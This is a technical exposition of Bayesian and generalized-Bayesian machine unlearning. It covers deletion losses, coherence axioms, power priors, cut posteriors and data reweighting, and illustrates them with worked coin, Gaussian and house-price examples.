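Anyone who accepts Bayes' rule has to accept the division formula, because it follows by algebra. Montcho and colleagues also want to show that its result is the best replacement for the old belief, and for this they adapt an argument about learning. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated inference as a process with inputs and outputs. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood. The outputs are a new belief q(θ), whose form is left open, and p(D), the average of the likelihood over the prior. If E_q denotes an average over values of θ drawn from q, Zellner's measures are

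output information = E_q[log q(θ)] + log p(D)

input information = E_q[log p(θ)] + E_q[log p(D | θ)]

Zellner proposed that a good updating rule should make output information equal to input information. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution q that minimizes output information minus input information, and the difference at the minimum is zero, so Zellner called Bayes' rule 100% efficient.

The original proof used the calculus of variations. In a comment printed with Zellner's article, Solomon Kullback, one of the two statisticians after whom the KL divergence is named, pointed out a shorter one. Collecting the logarithms gives

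output − input = E_q[ log( q(θ) × p(D) / (p(θ) × p(D | θ)) ) ] = KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The result is immediate, because the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at the posterior.

For the 20 coin tosses, the belief Beta(15,7) gives an output and an input of −12.69. If the learner ignores the tosses and keeps the flat prior, the output is −13.61 and the input is −20. The difference of 6.39 is the same divergence of the prior from the posterior that appeared earlier.

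This last result is odd, because the learner who ignored the data has more output than input. Zellner had described inefficient rules as ones whose output is less than their input, but with these measures the output can never be less than the input. Kullback recommended giving every measure a minus sign, which reverses the comparison, so that ignoring the tosses counts as a loss. Zellner kept the original signs, arguing that a sharply peaked distribution should count as more informative than a flat one.

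The minimizer is the same under either convention, but the difference is hard to interpret as an amount of information lost or invented. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, another commentator, wanted a rule that neither ignores input information nor adds false information. Zellner's criterion measures both faults with a single number that always has the same sign.

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) make a related objection in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, using Kullback's signs. On their reading, no rule can create information, and every rule except Bayes' rule loses some. Yet we would normally call a belief more informative than the posterior if it were more concentrated around the true value of θ. They conclude that Bayes' rule is unique in this argument because of the chosen measure of information.

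The statistician José Bernardo had already questioned one part of that measure, the average log-likelihood. It is not the logarithm of a probability distribution over θ, and he asked what it was supposed to be information about. Zellner replied with a Gaussian example in which the measure falls as q becomes more spread out or moves away from the sample mean. The example shows that the measure can behave sensibly, but other measures might too.

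### The deletion loss

To adapt this argument to deletion, Montcho and colleagues turn the old outputs into inputs. The learner starts with the full posterior p(θ | D) and the probability p(D), and subtracts the contribution of the forget set. It ends with a new belief q(θ) and the probability p(D_r) of the retained data. The deletion loss is again output minus input:

Δ(q) = E_q[log q(θ) + log p(D_r)] − E_q[log p(θ | D) + log p(D) − log p(D_f | θ, D_r)]

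The minus sign before the final term stands for the removal of the information in the forget set.

The proof that this loss is a KL divergence takes two steps. Since p(D) = p(D_r) × p(D_f | D_r), the difference log p(D_r) − log p(D) equals log(1/p(D_f | D_r)), which is log C. Now let q* be the full posterior after division and normalization:

q*(θ) = p(θ | D) / (C × p(D_f | θ, D_r))

Collecting the logarithms then gives

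Δ(q) = E_q[ log( q(θ) / q*(θ) ) ] = KL(q ‖ q*)

The loss has a unique minimizer, q*, where it equals zero (their Theorem 1). This follows from the properties of the divergence. A corollary identifies q* as the leave-data-out posterior, which we already know from the division rule. The proof does not assume conditional independence, so the theorem also applies to the two instruments with a shared error.

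For the deletion of five heads, the loss is zero at Beta(10,7), 0.35 if the learner leaves its belief at Beta(15,7), and 3.71 if it returns to the flat prior. By this measure, forgetting all the tosses is about ten times as bad as forgetting none, though a person who asked for the deletion might disagree. In the Gaussian example, the loss from leaving the belief unchanged is 2.60, because the three outlying points had moved the belief much further than the five heads did.

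### What the theorem adds

The theorem leads to the same belief as the division rule. Its proof uses Bayes' rule both to evaluate C and to identify q*, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts Bayes' rule. The additional claim that the leave-data-out posterior is optimal is only as strong as the case for the deletion loss.

Montcho and colleagues introduce the loss "by analogy" with Zellner's. Its final term is the log-likelihood that Bernardo questioned, with the sign reversed, and the weight on this term determines how much data is removed. If we leave the term out, the minimizer is the old posterior. If we halve its weight, the minimizer in the coin example is Beta(12.5,7), which corresponds to removing two and a half heads.

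Zellner's requirement that output equal input gives some support for the full weight. In the coin example, the smallest possible difference between output and input is 2.32 without the final term, and it is still above zero with half the weight. But this test counts p(D_r) as the output, which already assumes that the result should reflect only the prior and the retain set.

Zellner saw the freedom to change the criterion as an advantage. Replying to the comments, Zellner observed that weighting the prior and the likelihood differently, to reflect their quality, would lead to a rule other than Bayes' theorem. Zellner's later summary, *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010), describes the outcome as "a number of optimal learning models, not just one". The criterion can also be changed for deletion, so calling the leave-data-out posterior optimal means optimal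 under this particular loss.

The mathematics was also partly known. Nguyen and colleagues had already proposed minimizing what they call the evidence upper bound:

U(q) = E_q[log p(D_f | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The first term rewards beliefs under which the deleted data are improbable, and the second penalizes moving far from the full posterior. Nguyen and colleagues proved that U(q) equals KL(q ‖ p(θ | D_r)) plus log p(D_f | D_r), where log p(D_f | D_r) does not depend on q. When the data are conditionally independent, the deletion loss is therefore U(q) minus a constant, so both have the same minimizer. Nguyen and colleagues took the retrained posterior as their target. Montcho and colleagues try to justify that target and also drop the independence assumption.

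The theorem is most useful when a learner cannot represent q* exactly. The learner can then minimize the deletion loss over a manageable family of distributions without first computing the leave-data-out posterior. Because the minimum over all distributions is zero, the remaining loss is the approximation error.

The theorem does not settle whether the learner should keep the rest of its model. Bruce Hill, another of Zellner's commentators, thought that statisticians should be free to revise a model or a prior after seeing the data, even if this breaks the balance between input and output. The sensor that jams after too many heads is a case that needs such a revision. Montcho and colleagues also argue for their target without using Zellner's measures. This argument covers data that enter through a general loss function, and it starts from the requirement that deleting two pieces of information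 one after the other should give the same belief as deleting them together.

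## Coherence requirements for removing a loss

A learner can divide out a likelihood only if it has one. But developers train many models by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly a parameter value fits the data, and a loss need not come from a probability model. Montcho and colleagues' other argument covers this case.

### Learning from a loss

Suppose we want to know the median house price in a city. To use Bayes' rule, we would have to model the whole distribution of prices, although we want only one number. In *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) propose connecting the data to that number through a loss. The median is the value θ with the smallest average distance |θ − x| from the prices x, so we can use this distance as the loss without modelling how prices vary.

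Sometimes the unknown does not determine a probability for the data. In clustering, for example, the unknown is a way of dividing observations into groups. Bissiri and colleagues analyse the Republican share of the presidential vote in 16 southern US states from 1900 to 1968. They score each grouping by the squared distances of the results from their group means, and obtain a probability distribution over groupings. Under this distribution, there is considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong in the same group.

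Some common classifiers also use losses that do not correspond to any likelihood. A support vector machine gives each item a score s and compares it with the item's label y, which is +1 or −1, using the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y × s). For exp(−loss) to give the probabilities of the two labels, its values for those labels must add up to the same total at every score, but they add up to 0.74 when s is 0 and 1.14 when s is 1. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss reproduces Bayes' rule only if it is the negative log-likelihood of some model, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Adding such a term does not make the hinge loss a negative log-likelihood, because no reweighting of the two labels makes the totals equal at scores of −1, 0 and 1.

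A generalized posterior puts the loss where Bayes' rule has the negative log-likelihood:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−w × ℓ(θ, D))

Here ℓ(θ, D) is the total loss on the data, and the loss weight w determines how strongly the data count against the prior. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is Bayes' rule. For other losses, someone must choose w, because a loss has no natural scale. If we record house prices in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the absolute loss falls by a factor of a thousand, and w has to rise by the same factor to give the same belief. Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to choose w without recommending one. In the election example, two settings of the same method gave values of 0.0012 and 0.0036 for w.

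### Updating in one step or two

The exponential in this formula needs a justification, since many other functions would also favour values of θ with a low loss. Bissiri and colleagues treat the new belief q as something the learner chooses, by minimizing

E_q[ℓ(θ, D)] + d(q, p)

The first term is the average loss under q, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior p. Without the penalty, the learner would put all its probability on the best-fitting value of θ.

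To find the right penalty, they require sequential coherence. If ψ(ℓ, p) is the belief that results from updating p on the loss ℓ, then for any two losses

ψ(ℓ_2, ψ(ℓ_1, p)) = ψ(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2, p)

The coin learner satisfied this condition when it reached Beta(15,7) whether it processed the 20 tosses together or in two batches of ten. The candidates for the penalty are the g-divergences,

D_g(q, p) = ∫ p(θ) × g( q(θ) / p(θ) ) dθ

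where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. Choosing g(x) = x log x gives the KL divergence, and g(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, had already proved that only positive multiples of the KL divergence make updating coherent for every loss. With that penalty, the minimizer is the generalized posterior, and w is one divided by the multiple.

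One step of the proof shows that some of the alternatives, such as the chi-squared penalty, let a finite loss reduce a probability to exactly zero. If θ has two equally probable values, a loss difference of 4 is enough. Suppose one loss eliminates the first value of θ and another eliminates the second. Whichever loss the learner processes first decides the outcome, because no later loss can raise a probability from zero. The KL penalty avoids this because the slope of x log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so no finite loss can reduce a positive probability to zero.

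### The deletion theorem

Montcho and colleagues impose the same condition on deletion. Let Del(ℓ, p) be the belief that remains after removing the loss ℓ from the current belief p. A deletion rule is sequentially coherent if

Del(ℓ_2, Del(ℓ_1, p)) = Del(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2, p)

whenever these deletions are possible. Because ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 equals ℓ_2 + ℓ_1, the order of the deletions can make no difference. The learner now chooses q to minimize

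−E_q[ℓ(θ)] + D_g(q, p)

The minus sign reverses the effect of learning, so the first term favors beliefs under which the deleted loss is high. The paper's Theorem 2 assumes that g is differentiable and that a unique minimizer exists. If deletion is also coherent for every permitted belief and loss, D_g must be a positive multiple of the KL divergence.

The proof needs only two possible values of θ. Suppose the current belief gives the first value probability p_0, and deletion changes this to p_1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

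g′(p_1/p_0) − g′((1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0)) = loss at the first value − loss at the second

A(p_1, p_0) denotes the left-hand side. If a further deletion takes p_1 to p_2, the two loss differences are A(p_1, p_0) and A(p_2, p_1). Deleting both losses at once must also lead to p_2, so A(p_2, p_0) must equal A(p_1, p_0) + A(p_2, p_1).

Now write p_0 = t, p_1 = tx and p_2 = txy, and let t shrink to zero. The ratios for the second value of θ all approach 1, which leaves

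g′(xy) − g′(1) = [g′(x) − g′(1)] + [g′(y) − g′(1)]

The function g′(x) − g′(1) therefore turns products into sums, and the only continuous functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm, c log x. Integrating g′ gives c × x log x plus a multiple of x − 1. The second term contributes nothing to the divergence because both beliefs total 1, so the penalty is c × KL(q ‖ p). The constant c must be positive, because a negative c would violate convexity and with c = 0 the minimizer would not be unique.

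With v = 1/c, the objective becomes −v × E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p), and its minimizer is

q*(θ) = p(θ) × exp(v × ℓ(θ)) / C, where C = ∫ p(θ) × exp(v × ℓ(θ)) dθ

The objective equals KL(q ‖ q*) − log C. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero at q*, so q* minimizes the objective. Deletion raises the probability of parameter values that fitted the deleted data badly, while the penalty stops the learner from moving all its probability to the worst-fitting value.

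### Deleting two house prices

Suppose the median house price is either 2 or 3, in units of $100,000, and the two are equally probable at first. Three houses sold for 1, 2.5 and 5. The total absolute loss is 4.5 for both candidates, so the probability that the median is 2 stays at 0.5. The learner now has to delete the prices 1 and 5, using v = 1.

The price of 5 is at distance 3 from candidate 2 and distance 2 from candidate 3. Deleting it multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by exp(3 − 2), or about 2.72, and raises the probability of 2 to 0.731. Deleting the price of 1 then divides the odds by the same factor and returns the probability to 0.5. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.269 and then returns to 0.5. If the learner deletes the two prices together, their combined loss is 4 for both candidates, so the probability stays at 0.5. The remaining price, 2.5, is equally far from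 2 and 3, so 0.5 is also the correct probability.

Bissiri and Walker give a formula for the minimizer under the chi-squared penalty. With the sign reversed for deletion, it multiplies each probability by 1 plus half the difference between that value's loss and the average loss. Deleting 5 and then 1 takes the probability of 2 from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.508, while deleting 1 and then 5 takes it to 0.375 and then to 0.492. Deleting both at once gives 0.5. With losses three times as large, the two orders end at 0.711 and 0.289, so the effect of a user's deletion request would depend on its place in the queue. Ordinary neural network training also depends on the order of its data, which matters when we apply these results to it.

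### Making deletion undo learning

Coherence does not determine v. In the coin example, the loss for k heads is −k × log θ, so deleting five heads from Beta(15,7) gives Beta(15 − 5v, 7). For any v, deleting two heads and then three gives the same result as deleting all five at once. Only v = 1 gives the correct belief, Beta(10,7). With v = 2, the learner would get Beta(5,7), as if it had removed ten heads, but its deletions would still be coherent with one another.

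Montcho and colleagues therefore also require that deleting a loss undo learning from it, a property they call inverse consistency. Learning from ℓ with weight w and then deleting it with weight v multiplies the original belief by exp((v − w) × ℓ(θ)), up to a constant. Unless the loss is the same for every θ, this factor leaves the belief unchanged only if v = w.

The deletion rule then gives the generalized posterior for the retained data. If ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the losses on the forget set and the retain set, and the total loss is their sum, then

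p(θ) × exp(−w × (ℓ_f(θ) + ℓ_r(θ))) × exp(w × ℓ_f(θ)) = p(θ) × exp(−w × ℓ_r(θ))

The ordinary division rule is the case where w is 1 and ℓ_f is −log p(D_f | θ, D_r).

Not every loss splits into separate contributions from each item. Suppose one group in the clustering example has the values 10, 20 and 30. Their mean is 20, and their squared distances from it add up to 200, of which the value 30 contributes 100. Deleting 30 changes the mean to 15 and the total to 50. The learner has to remove a loss of 150 rather than 100, because the deletion also changes the other values' distances from the mean. In general, ℓ_f has to be the loss on the full data minus the loss on the retain set. Calculating it requires the retained data, as with the two correlated instruments.

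### What the deletion theorem adds

Deleting a loss ℓ is the same as updating on the loss −ℓ. Bissiri and Walker's earlier theorem covers every real-valued loss for which a minimizer exists, including negative ones, so it already implies that coherent deletion needs a KL penalty. Their proof also uses two values of θ and reaches the same equation for g′. It assumes less, because they prove that g is differentiable and that the minimizer gives both values positive probability.

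Their framework also accepts information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero, which they represent by a loss proportional to θ². A learner could treat a request to forget some data as information of this kind, with loss −ℓ_f.

This also helps to answer whether v = w is an assumption or a result. Montcho and colleagues define learning and deletion as separate operations, each with its own weight, and their coherence condition never mixes the two. For them, inverse consistency is an extra assumption. If a single coherent rule ψ handles both positive and negative losses, however, then

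ψ(−ℓ, ψ(ℓ, p)) = ψ(0, p) = p

because a learner with nothing to gain from moving stays where it is. The equality v = w is then a consequence of coherence.

Inverse consistency also makes most of the other assumptions unnecessary. If learning is coherent, the learner could have reached its current belief by processing the retain set first and the forget set second. A deletion rule that undoes the last step from any starting belief must therefore return the belief based on the retain set alone. This argument requires only that learning is coherent and that deletion reverses it, so it needs no assumptions about divergences, minimization or the coherence of deletion. The second requirement is close to a definition of deletion, since a person who withdraws a record would reasonably object to a rule that left part of its influence behind.

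Theorem 2 is still useful because its objective, like the deletion loss, can guide an approximation. It also shows that deletions can be coherent with one another without being complete, which matters for methods that choose v below w to reduce the influence of data without removing it.

### When no minimizer exists

The rule also requires C to be finite. Bissiri and Walker prove that a minimizer under the KL penalty exists exactly when the corresponding integral is finite. If the integral is infinite, the learner can lower the objective without limit by extending q to values of θ with larger and larger deleted losses.

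Learning rarely has this problem. If the loss is never negative, exp(−w × ℓ) is at most 1, so with a proper prior the integral is also at most 1. Deletion multiplies by exp(v × ℓ), which can grow without bound. When v = w and the belief contains the loss, C is the normalizing integral for the retain set divided by the one for the full data. It is therefore finite whenever the generalized posterior for the retain set exists. A larger v removes this guarantee. In the coin example, Beta(15 − 5v, 7) stops being a distribution when v reaches 3, which is equivalent to deleting 15 heads.

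### A belief or a decision rule

Bissiri and colleagues regard the generalized posterior as a genuine belief about which value of θ minimizes the expected loss, and stress that it is not an approximation. McAlinn and Takanashi accept this only when the loss is equivalent to a negative log-likelihood. Otherwise, they argue, the distribution is a decision rule, and its weights are the frequencies with which to choose each value of θ to keep the loss low without straying too far from the "prior", which serves as a default.

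The absolute loss for house prices passes their test because, as x varies, the area under exp(−w × |θ − x|) is 2/w for every θ. The update is therefore Bayes' rule for a model in which prices follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of θ. Passing the test doesn't mean we have to believe the model. This one gives some probability to negative house prices, and we chose the loss to avoid modelling prices at all.

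The dispute affects what we can conclude from a deletion, but not the deletion formula. In the Bayesian case, a large C means that the deleted data were surprising. With a general loss, adding a constant c to ℓ_f leaves the belief unchanged but multiplies C by exp(w × c), so the size of C has no fixed meaning. The learner also lacks a likelihood for a report that the forget set is unreliable, so it cannot use ordinary conditioning to work out how far to discount the data. It has to choose a loss for the report or decide directly to delete.

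McAlinn and Takanashi also warn that order invariance does not show that the order of the data is uninformative. A Bayesian who treats observations as exchangeable believes that their order carries no information. The generalized posterior is order-invariant only because it depends on a sum of losses, which is the same in any order. If house prices rise steadily over the years, the generalized posterior is the same for any order of sales, even though the order is informative.

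A separate argument supports the KL penalty. Suppose a problem consists of two unrelated parts, each with its own parameters, default and loss. If the learner's solution to one part should not depend on the other, among g-divergences only multiples of the KL divergence meet this requirement. This argument is weaker when the parts interact, as with losses that rank items against each other or data that form a time series.

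### Beliefs normalized by their maximum

The same reasoning extends to beliefs that are not probabilities. A possibility function f(θ) takes values from 0 to 1, with a maximum of 1, but its values need not add up to a fixed total. A high value means that θ is compatible with what the learner knows. The possibility of a set is the largest value of f on that set, so a claim and its negation can both have possibility 1. Setting f(θ) = 1 everywhere expresses complete ignorance. A flat probability distribution does not quite do this, because it still assigns a definite probability to each range of values.

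Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive a learning rule for such beliefs:

f(θ | D) = f(θ) × exp(−w × ℓ(θ, D)) / M

where M is the maximum of the numerator over θ. (If the function approaches a highest value without reaching it, M is that limit.) For the coin, a learner who starts in complete ignorance and uses the negative log-likelihood with w = 1 ends with a curve proportional to θ^14 × (1 − θ)^6. It peaks at 0.7 and gives a fair coin a possibility of 0.19.

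They adapted their axioms from a second derivation by Bissiri and colleagues, which starts from conditions on the updating rule instead of a penalty. They also left possibilistic unlearning as an open problem. Montcho and colleagues take it up with five axioms for deletion:

- Sequential coherence is the same condition as before.
- Restriction compatibility requires that ruling out some values of θ before a deletion have the same effect as ruling them out afterwards. Without it, the comparison between two values could depend on the losses at others.
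- Relative monotonicity concerns pairs of values. The more the deleted loss at a exceeded the loss at b, the more the deletion must favour a over b. This reverses the direction of the learning axiom.
- Deleting a loss that is the same for every θ must leave the belief unchanged.
- Adding a constant to a loss must not change the effect of deleting it.

The last axiom is redundant. Sequential coherence implies that deleting ℓ + c is the same as deleting ℓ and then c, and the fourth axiom implies that deleting c has no effect.

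By Theorem 3, the learner must multiply f(θ) by exp(v × ℓ(θ)) and divide by the new maximum. The axioms again leave v open. Inverse consistency requires v = w, which gives the possibility function that the learner would have reached from the retained data alone. In the coin example, deleting five heads moves the function's peak from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the possibility of a fair coin from 0.19 to 0.74. Replacing ℓ by −ℓ turns the deletion axioms into learning axioms, so this theorem, too, largely restates the one for learning.

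Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif require θ to have at least three possible values. Theorem 3 also needs this condition, although its statement omits it. With only two values, a learner could cube the log-odds between them, add the difference in deleted loss, and take the cube root. This rule satisfies all five axioms. It fails with three values a, b and c, because the log-odds of a against c must equal the log-odds of a against b plus those of b against c. Suppose all three start equally probable, and the deleted loss at a is 1 higher than at b and 2 higher than at c. The rule gives log-odds of 1 for a against b and 1 for b against c, but only 1.26 for a against c. The exponential rule with v = 1 gives 1, 1 and 2, as required.

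After a valid deletion, a possibility function must have a finite maximum, whereas a probability density must have a finite integral. Deleting five heads with weight v leaves θ^(14 − 5v) × (1 − θ)^6, which has a finite integral for every v below 3 but a finite maximum only up to v = 2.8. The possibilistic condition is easier to meet in other cases, such as a constant function on the whole number line, which has a finite maximum but an infinite integral. In the earlier Gaussian example, deleting all ten measurements left no probability distribution, but a possibilistic learner who started in complete ignorance could delete all ten and return to that state.

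## Reducing the weight of data without deleting it

A learner who only partly distrusts the forget set can remove part of its influence. Suppose the data are conditionally independent given θ and the learner wants to keep a weight a, between 0 and 1, on the forget set. It then divides by a fractional power of the likelihood:

p_a(θ) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(D_f | θ)^(1 − a) ∝ p(θ | D_r) × p(D_f | θ)^a

Setting a = 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a = 0 gives the leave-data-out posterior. This amounts to choosing v below w in the deletion rule of Montcho and colleagues, which is sequentially coherent for any v.

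In the coin example, halving the influence of the five heads turns Beta(15,7) into Beta(12.5,7). Its mean is 0.641, compared with 0.682 for the full data and 0.588 after deleting the five heads entirely.

A fractional weight on a Gaussian measurement is equivalent to extra noise. Halving the weight has the same effect as doubling the noise variance, so a learner that decided its instrument was that much noisier than it had assumed would reach the same belief by Bayes' rule. Coin tosses have no such interpretation. If θ is the probability of heads, a half-weight toss would need probabilities proportional to √θ for heads and √(1 − θ) for tails. These add up to about 1.41 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one, so no constant factor makes both sums equal 1. No probability model of a toss gives that likelihood, and the weight needs some other justification.

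Withdrawn consent cannot justify a partial weight, because it requires the data's weight, a, to be zero. Partial weights suit cases in which the learner is allowed to use the data but doubts their relevance or quality.

### Power priors

Medical statisticians face such doubts when they want to use an old trial in the analysis of a new one, because patients, treatments and measurements may have changed. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 before the new data arrive. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* uses it to carry information from the E1684 trial into the analysis of a later trial, E1690. If we treat the old data as the forget set and the new data as the retain set, the posterior is p_a.

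Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*, gave a justification for this form. As Ye, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, they proved that p_a is the unique distribution q that minimizes

(1 − a) × KL(q ‖ p(θ | D_r)) + a × KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The first divergence penalizes moving away from the posterior without the old data, and the second penalizes moving away from the full posterior. The proof is to collect the logarithms, which turns the sum into KL(q ‖ p_a) plus a constant, because p_a is proportional to p(θ | D_r)^(1 − a) × p(θ | D)^a. For the five heads with a = 0.5, the sum is 0.097 at Beta(12.5,7), 0.175 if the learner keeps the full posterior, and 0.220 if it deletes the heads completely.

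If we swap the arguments of both divergences, the minimizer becomes the mixture (1 − a) × p(θ | D_r) + a × p(θ | D), which has the same form as the belief of a learner who suspects a stuck sensor. New tosses change the mixture's weights, because they are evidence about whether the sensor was working, whereas in the power prior a stays where the learner set it.

Zellner's criterion can also produce the power prior. If we multiply the forget set's log-likelihood by a in the input information and replace p(D) in the output information with the matching normalizing constant, then output minus input is KL(q ‖ p_a), and the power prior is 100% efficient. But this holds for every a, even a = 0, where the learner ignores the forget set and is still fully efficient because the forget set no longer counts as input information. The 2003 theorem has the same limitation, since it takes a as given.

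### How much weight to keep

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best weight for predicting the retained data. Let N_f be the number of items in the forget set, d the number of parameters, and K the average KL divergence, per item, from the distribution behind the forget set to the one behind the retain set. For large samples and smooth models, the expected extra loss compared with predicting from the true distribution is a constant plus

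−(d/2) × log a + a × (N_f × K + d/2)

Lowering a discards information, which raises the first term. Raising a lets in more bias and noise from the forget set, which raises the second. The sum is smallest at

a* = d / (2 × N_f × K + d)

If both sets come from the same distribution, K is zero and the learner should keep the forget set at full weight. Otherwise, the forget set is worth at most d/(2K) items, however large it is.

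Reznik checks the formula with exact calculations for coins. Suppose a learner has 1,000 old tosses from a coin with a 30% chance of heads and wants to predict 4,096 tosses of a fair coin. The best weight is about 0.006, so the old tosses count as about six. The extra loss is then 3.2, compared with 67.4 at full weight. The standard large-sample formula gives about 3.9 if the old tosses are deleted, so deletion is nearly as good as the best weight. If the old coin has a 45% chance of heads, the best weight is about 0.09 and the extra loss is 1.9, compared with 4.8 at full weight and about 3.9 after deletion. Discounting has a larger advantage over deletion in this case because the old coin is similar enough to the fair one to be informative.

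The weight does not have to be precise, because doubling the ideal value adds a penalty of only about 0.15 per parameter. Reznik also finds that discounting all the old data predicts better than keeping a smaller subset at full weight, with a gain that approaches d/2 for a large forget set. However, the formula needs K, and how to allow for errors in estimating K remains an open problem.

Another option is to give a its own prior and infer it. Ye and colleagues show that the simplest way of doing this goes wrong. Multiplying a likelihood by a constant c normally has no effect on a Bayesian's conclusions, but here c becomes c^a and changes the belief about a. For 14 heads in 20 tosses, we can use the probability of the exact sequence or that of the total, which is 38,760 times as large. Both give the same evidence about θ, but using the total multiplies the odds of full weight against zero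 weight by 38,760. The normalized power prior fixes this by dividing by ∫ p(θ) × p(D_f | θ)^a dθ.

Even with this correction, a small forget set gives little evidence about its own weight. In the coin example, a learner starts with a uniform prior on a, which has an average of 0.5. After comparing the five heads with the other 15 tosses, the learner has an average weight of about 0.45. The prior on a can still affect the result when there is more data, so *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) presents priors designed to favour borrowing when the datasets agree and limit it when they conflict.

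Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, argue against inferring a loss weight jointly with θ from the same data. They choose it by its performance on held-out data instead. They also show that the best weight can be zero. In one of their examples, the unknown is a Gaussian mean μ with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data have mean m. If the aim is to give the true μ as high a posterior density as possible, their formula implies that the learner should discard the training data exactly when

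(μ − m)² ≥ 1 + m²

Suppose the true value μ is 1 and the current belief is 0. Data with mean −1 should get no weight, because they move the belief away from 1. Data with mean 3 are equally far from the truth, but they should get some weight because they move the belief towards 1. The size of the error is therefore not enough to decide whether to delete the data.

Other recent work chooses a single weight for all the data so that the posterior's uncertainty is realistic. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) speeds up a method that makes 95% intervals contain the target about 95% of the time, and extends it to separate weights for groups of data. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) points out that a single weight can correct the uncertainty in every direction of parameter space only in a special case. These methods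 can fix overconfidence, but a well-calibrated interval can still be centred in the wrong place if the forget set is biased.

### Cutting influence on selected parameters

Sometimes a learner distrusts what a dataset implies about one parameter but still needs it to estimate another. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, study models built from modules, each with its own data. One of their examples combines a few trusted measurements of a quantity θ_1 with many measurements from a source that has an unknown bias θ_2. The trusted measurements, D_r, have mean θ_1, and the others, D_f, have mean θ_1 + θ_2. The cut posterior is

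p_cut(θ_1, θ_2) = p(θ_1 | D_r) × p(θ_2 | θ_1, D_f)

The learner estimates θ_1 from the trusted data alone, then uses the distrusted data to estimate the bias, θ_2, for each possible value of θ_1. Jacob and colleagues show that this is equivalent to dividing the full posterior by p(D_f | θ_1), the likelihood of the distrusted data averaged over θ_2. Complete deletion would divide by p(D_f | θ_1, θ_2) and remove what the learner had found out about the bias.

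Suppose there are four trusted measurements with mean 0 and 100 others with mean 1, all with noise variance 1. The prior for θ_1 is flat, and the prior for the bias has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The table gives the mean of each parameter. Its last column gives the mean of θ_1 if the learner later conditions on the bias being exactly 1.

| Belief | θ_1 | θ_2 | θ_1 after learning that θ_2 = 1 |
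|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cut posterior | 0 | 0.5 | −0.93 |
| Leave-data-out posterior | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full posterior attributes almost the whole discrepancy to θ_1 because the prior wrongly assigns a large bias almost no probability. The cut posterior keeps this error out of the estimate of θ_1 and recovers half the bias.

The usual objection to a cut posterior is that it is not an ordinary posterior. Lee and colleagues write that cutting "is not Bayesian inference", because the second dataset does not inform the shared parameter. The last column shows a practical consequence. When the learner conditions on the true bias, its estimate of θ_1 becomes almost as wrong as the full posterior's was, in the opposite direction. This happens because D_f still links θ_1 and θ_2 in the cut posterior, but the factor that would keep this link consistent with the data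 is missing. To avoid the error, the learner has to add the new information to the model and construct the cut again. The leave-data-out posterior does not need this step, so deletion is safer if the learner expects to keep updating and can do without an estimate of the bias.

The justification for cutting is that a wrong model can make an ordinary posterior predict badly. Jacob and colleagues give an example in which the data have mean 0 and variance 2, but the model assumes variance 1 around an unknown mean. If the prior on the unknown mean has mean 0 and variance 1, it predicts the data perfectly. As data accumulate, the posterior becomes certain that the mean is 0, and the variance of its predictions falls to 1. They therefore suggest scoring candidate beliefs by their predictions. The learner first chooses the belief about θ_1 that best predicts the trusted data, then chooses among the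 joint beliefs that agree with it. They warn that good prediction does not guarantee good estimates, because θ_1 can mean different things in the two modules if one of them is wrong.

*Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) connects the full and cut posteriors with an influence parameter. In one later version, the learner multiplies p(θ_1 | D_r) by p(D_f | θ_1)^γ, so γ = 0 gives the cut posterior and γ = 1 gives the full one. A small γ can help when the trusted data are scarce, because the reduction in uncertainty may be worth a little bias. None of these posteriors would satisfy a request to erase D_f, since D_f still determines the estimate of the bias.

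### Inferring a weight for every item

The methods so far require someone to identify the suspect data. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, instead give each item x_i its own unknown weight w_i and infer the weights together with θ:

p(θ, w | D) ∝ p(θ) × ∏_i p(w_i) × p(x_i | θ)^(w_i)

The prior on the weights keeps them from all falling to zero. For example, under a Gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 1, the most probable weight for a given θ is 1/(1 − log p(x_i | θ)). An item with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.59, while one with probability 0.001 gets 0.13. Wang and colleagues use Gamma priors only for their theory and prefer other priors in practice, which work on the same principle.

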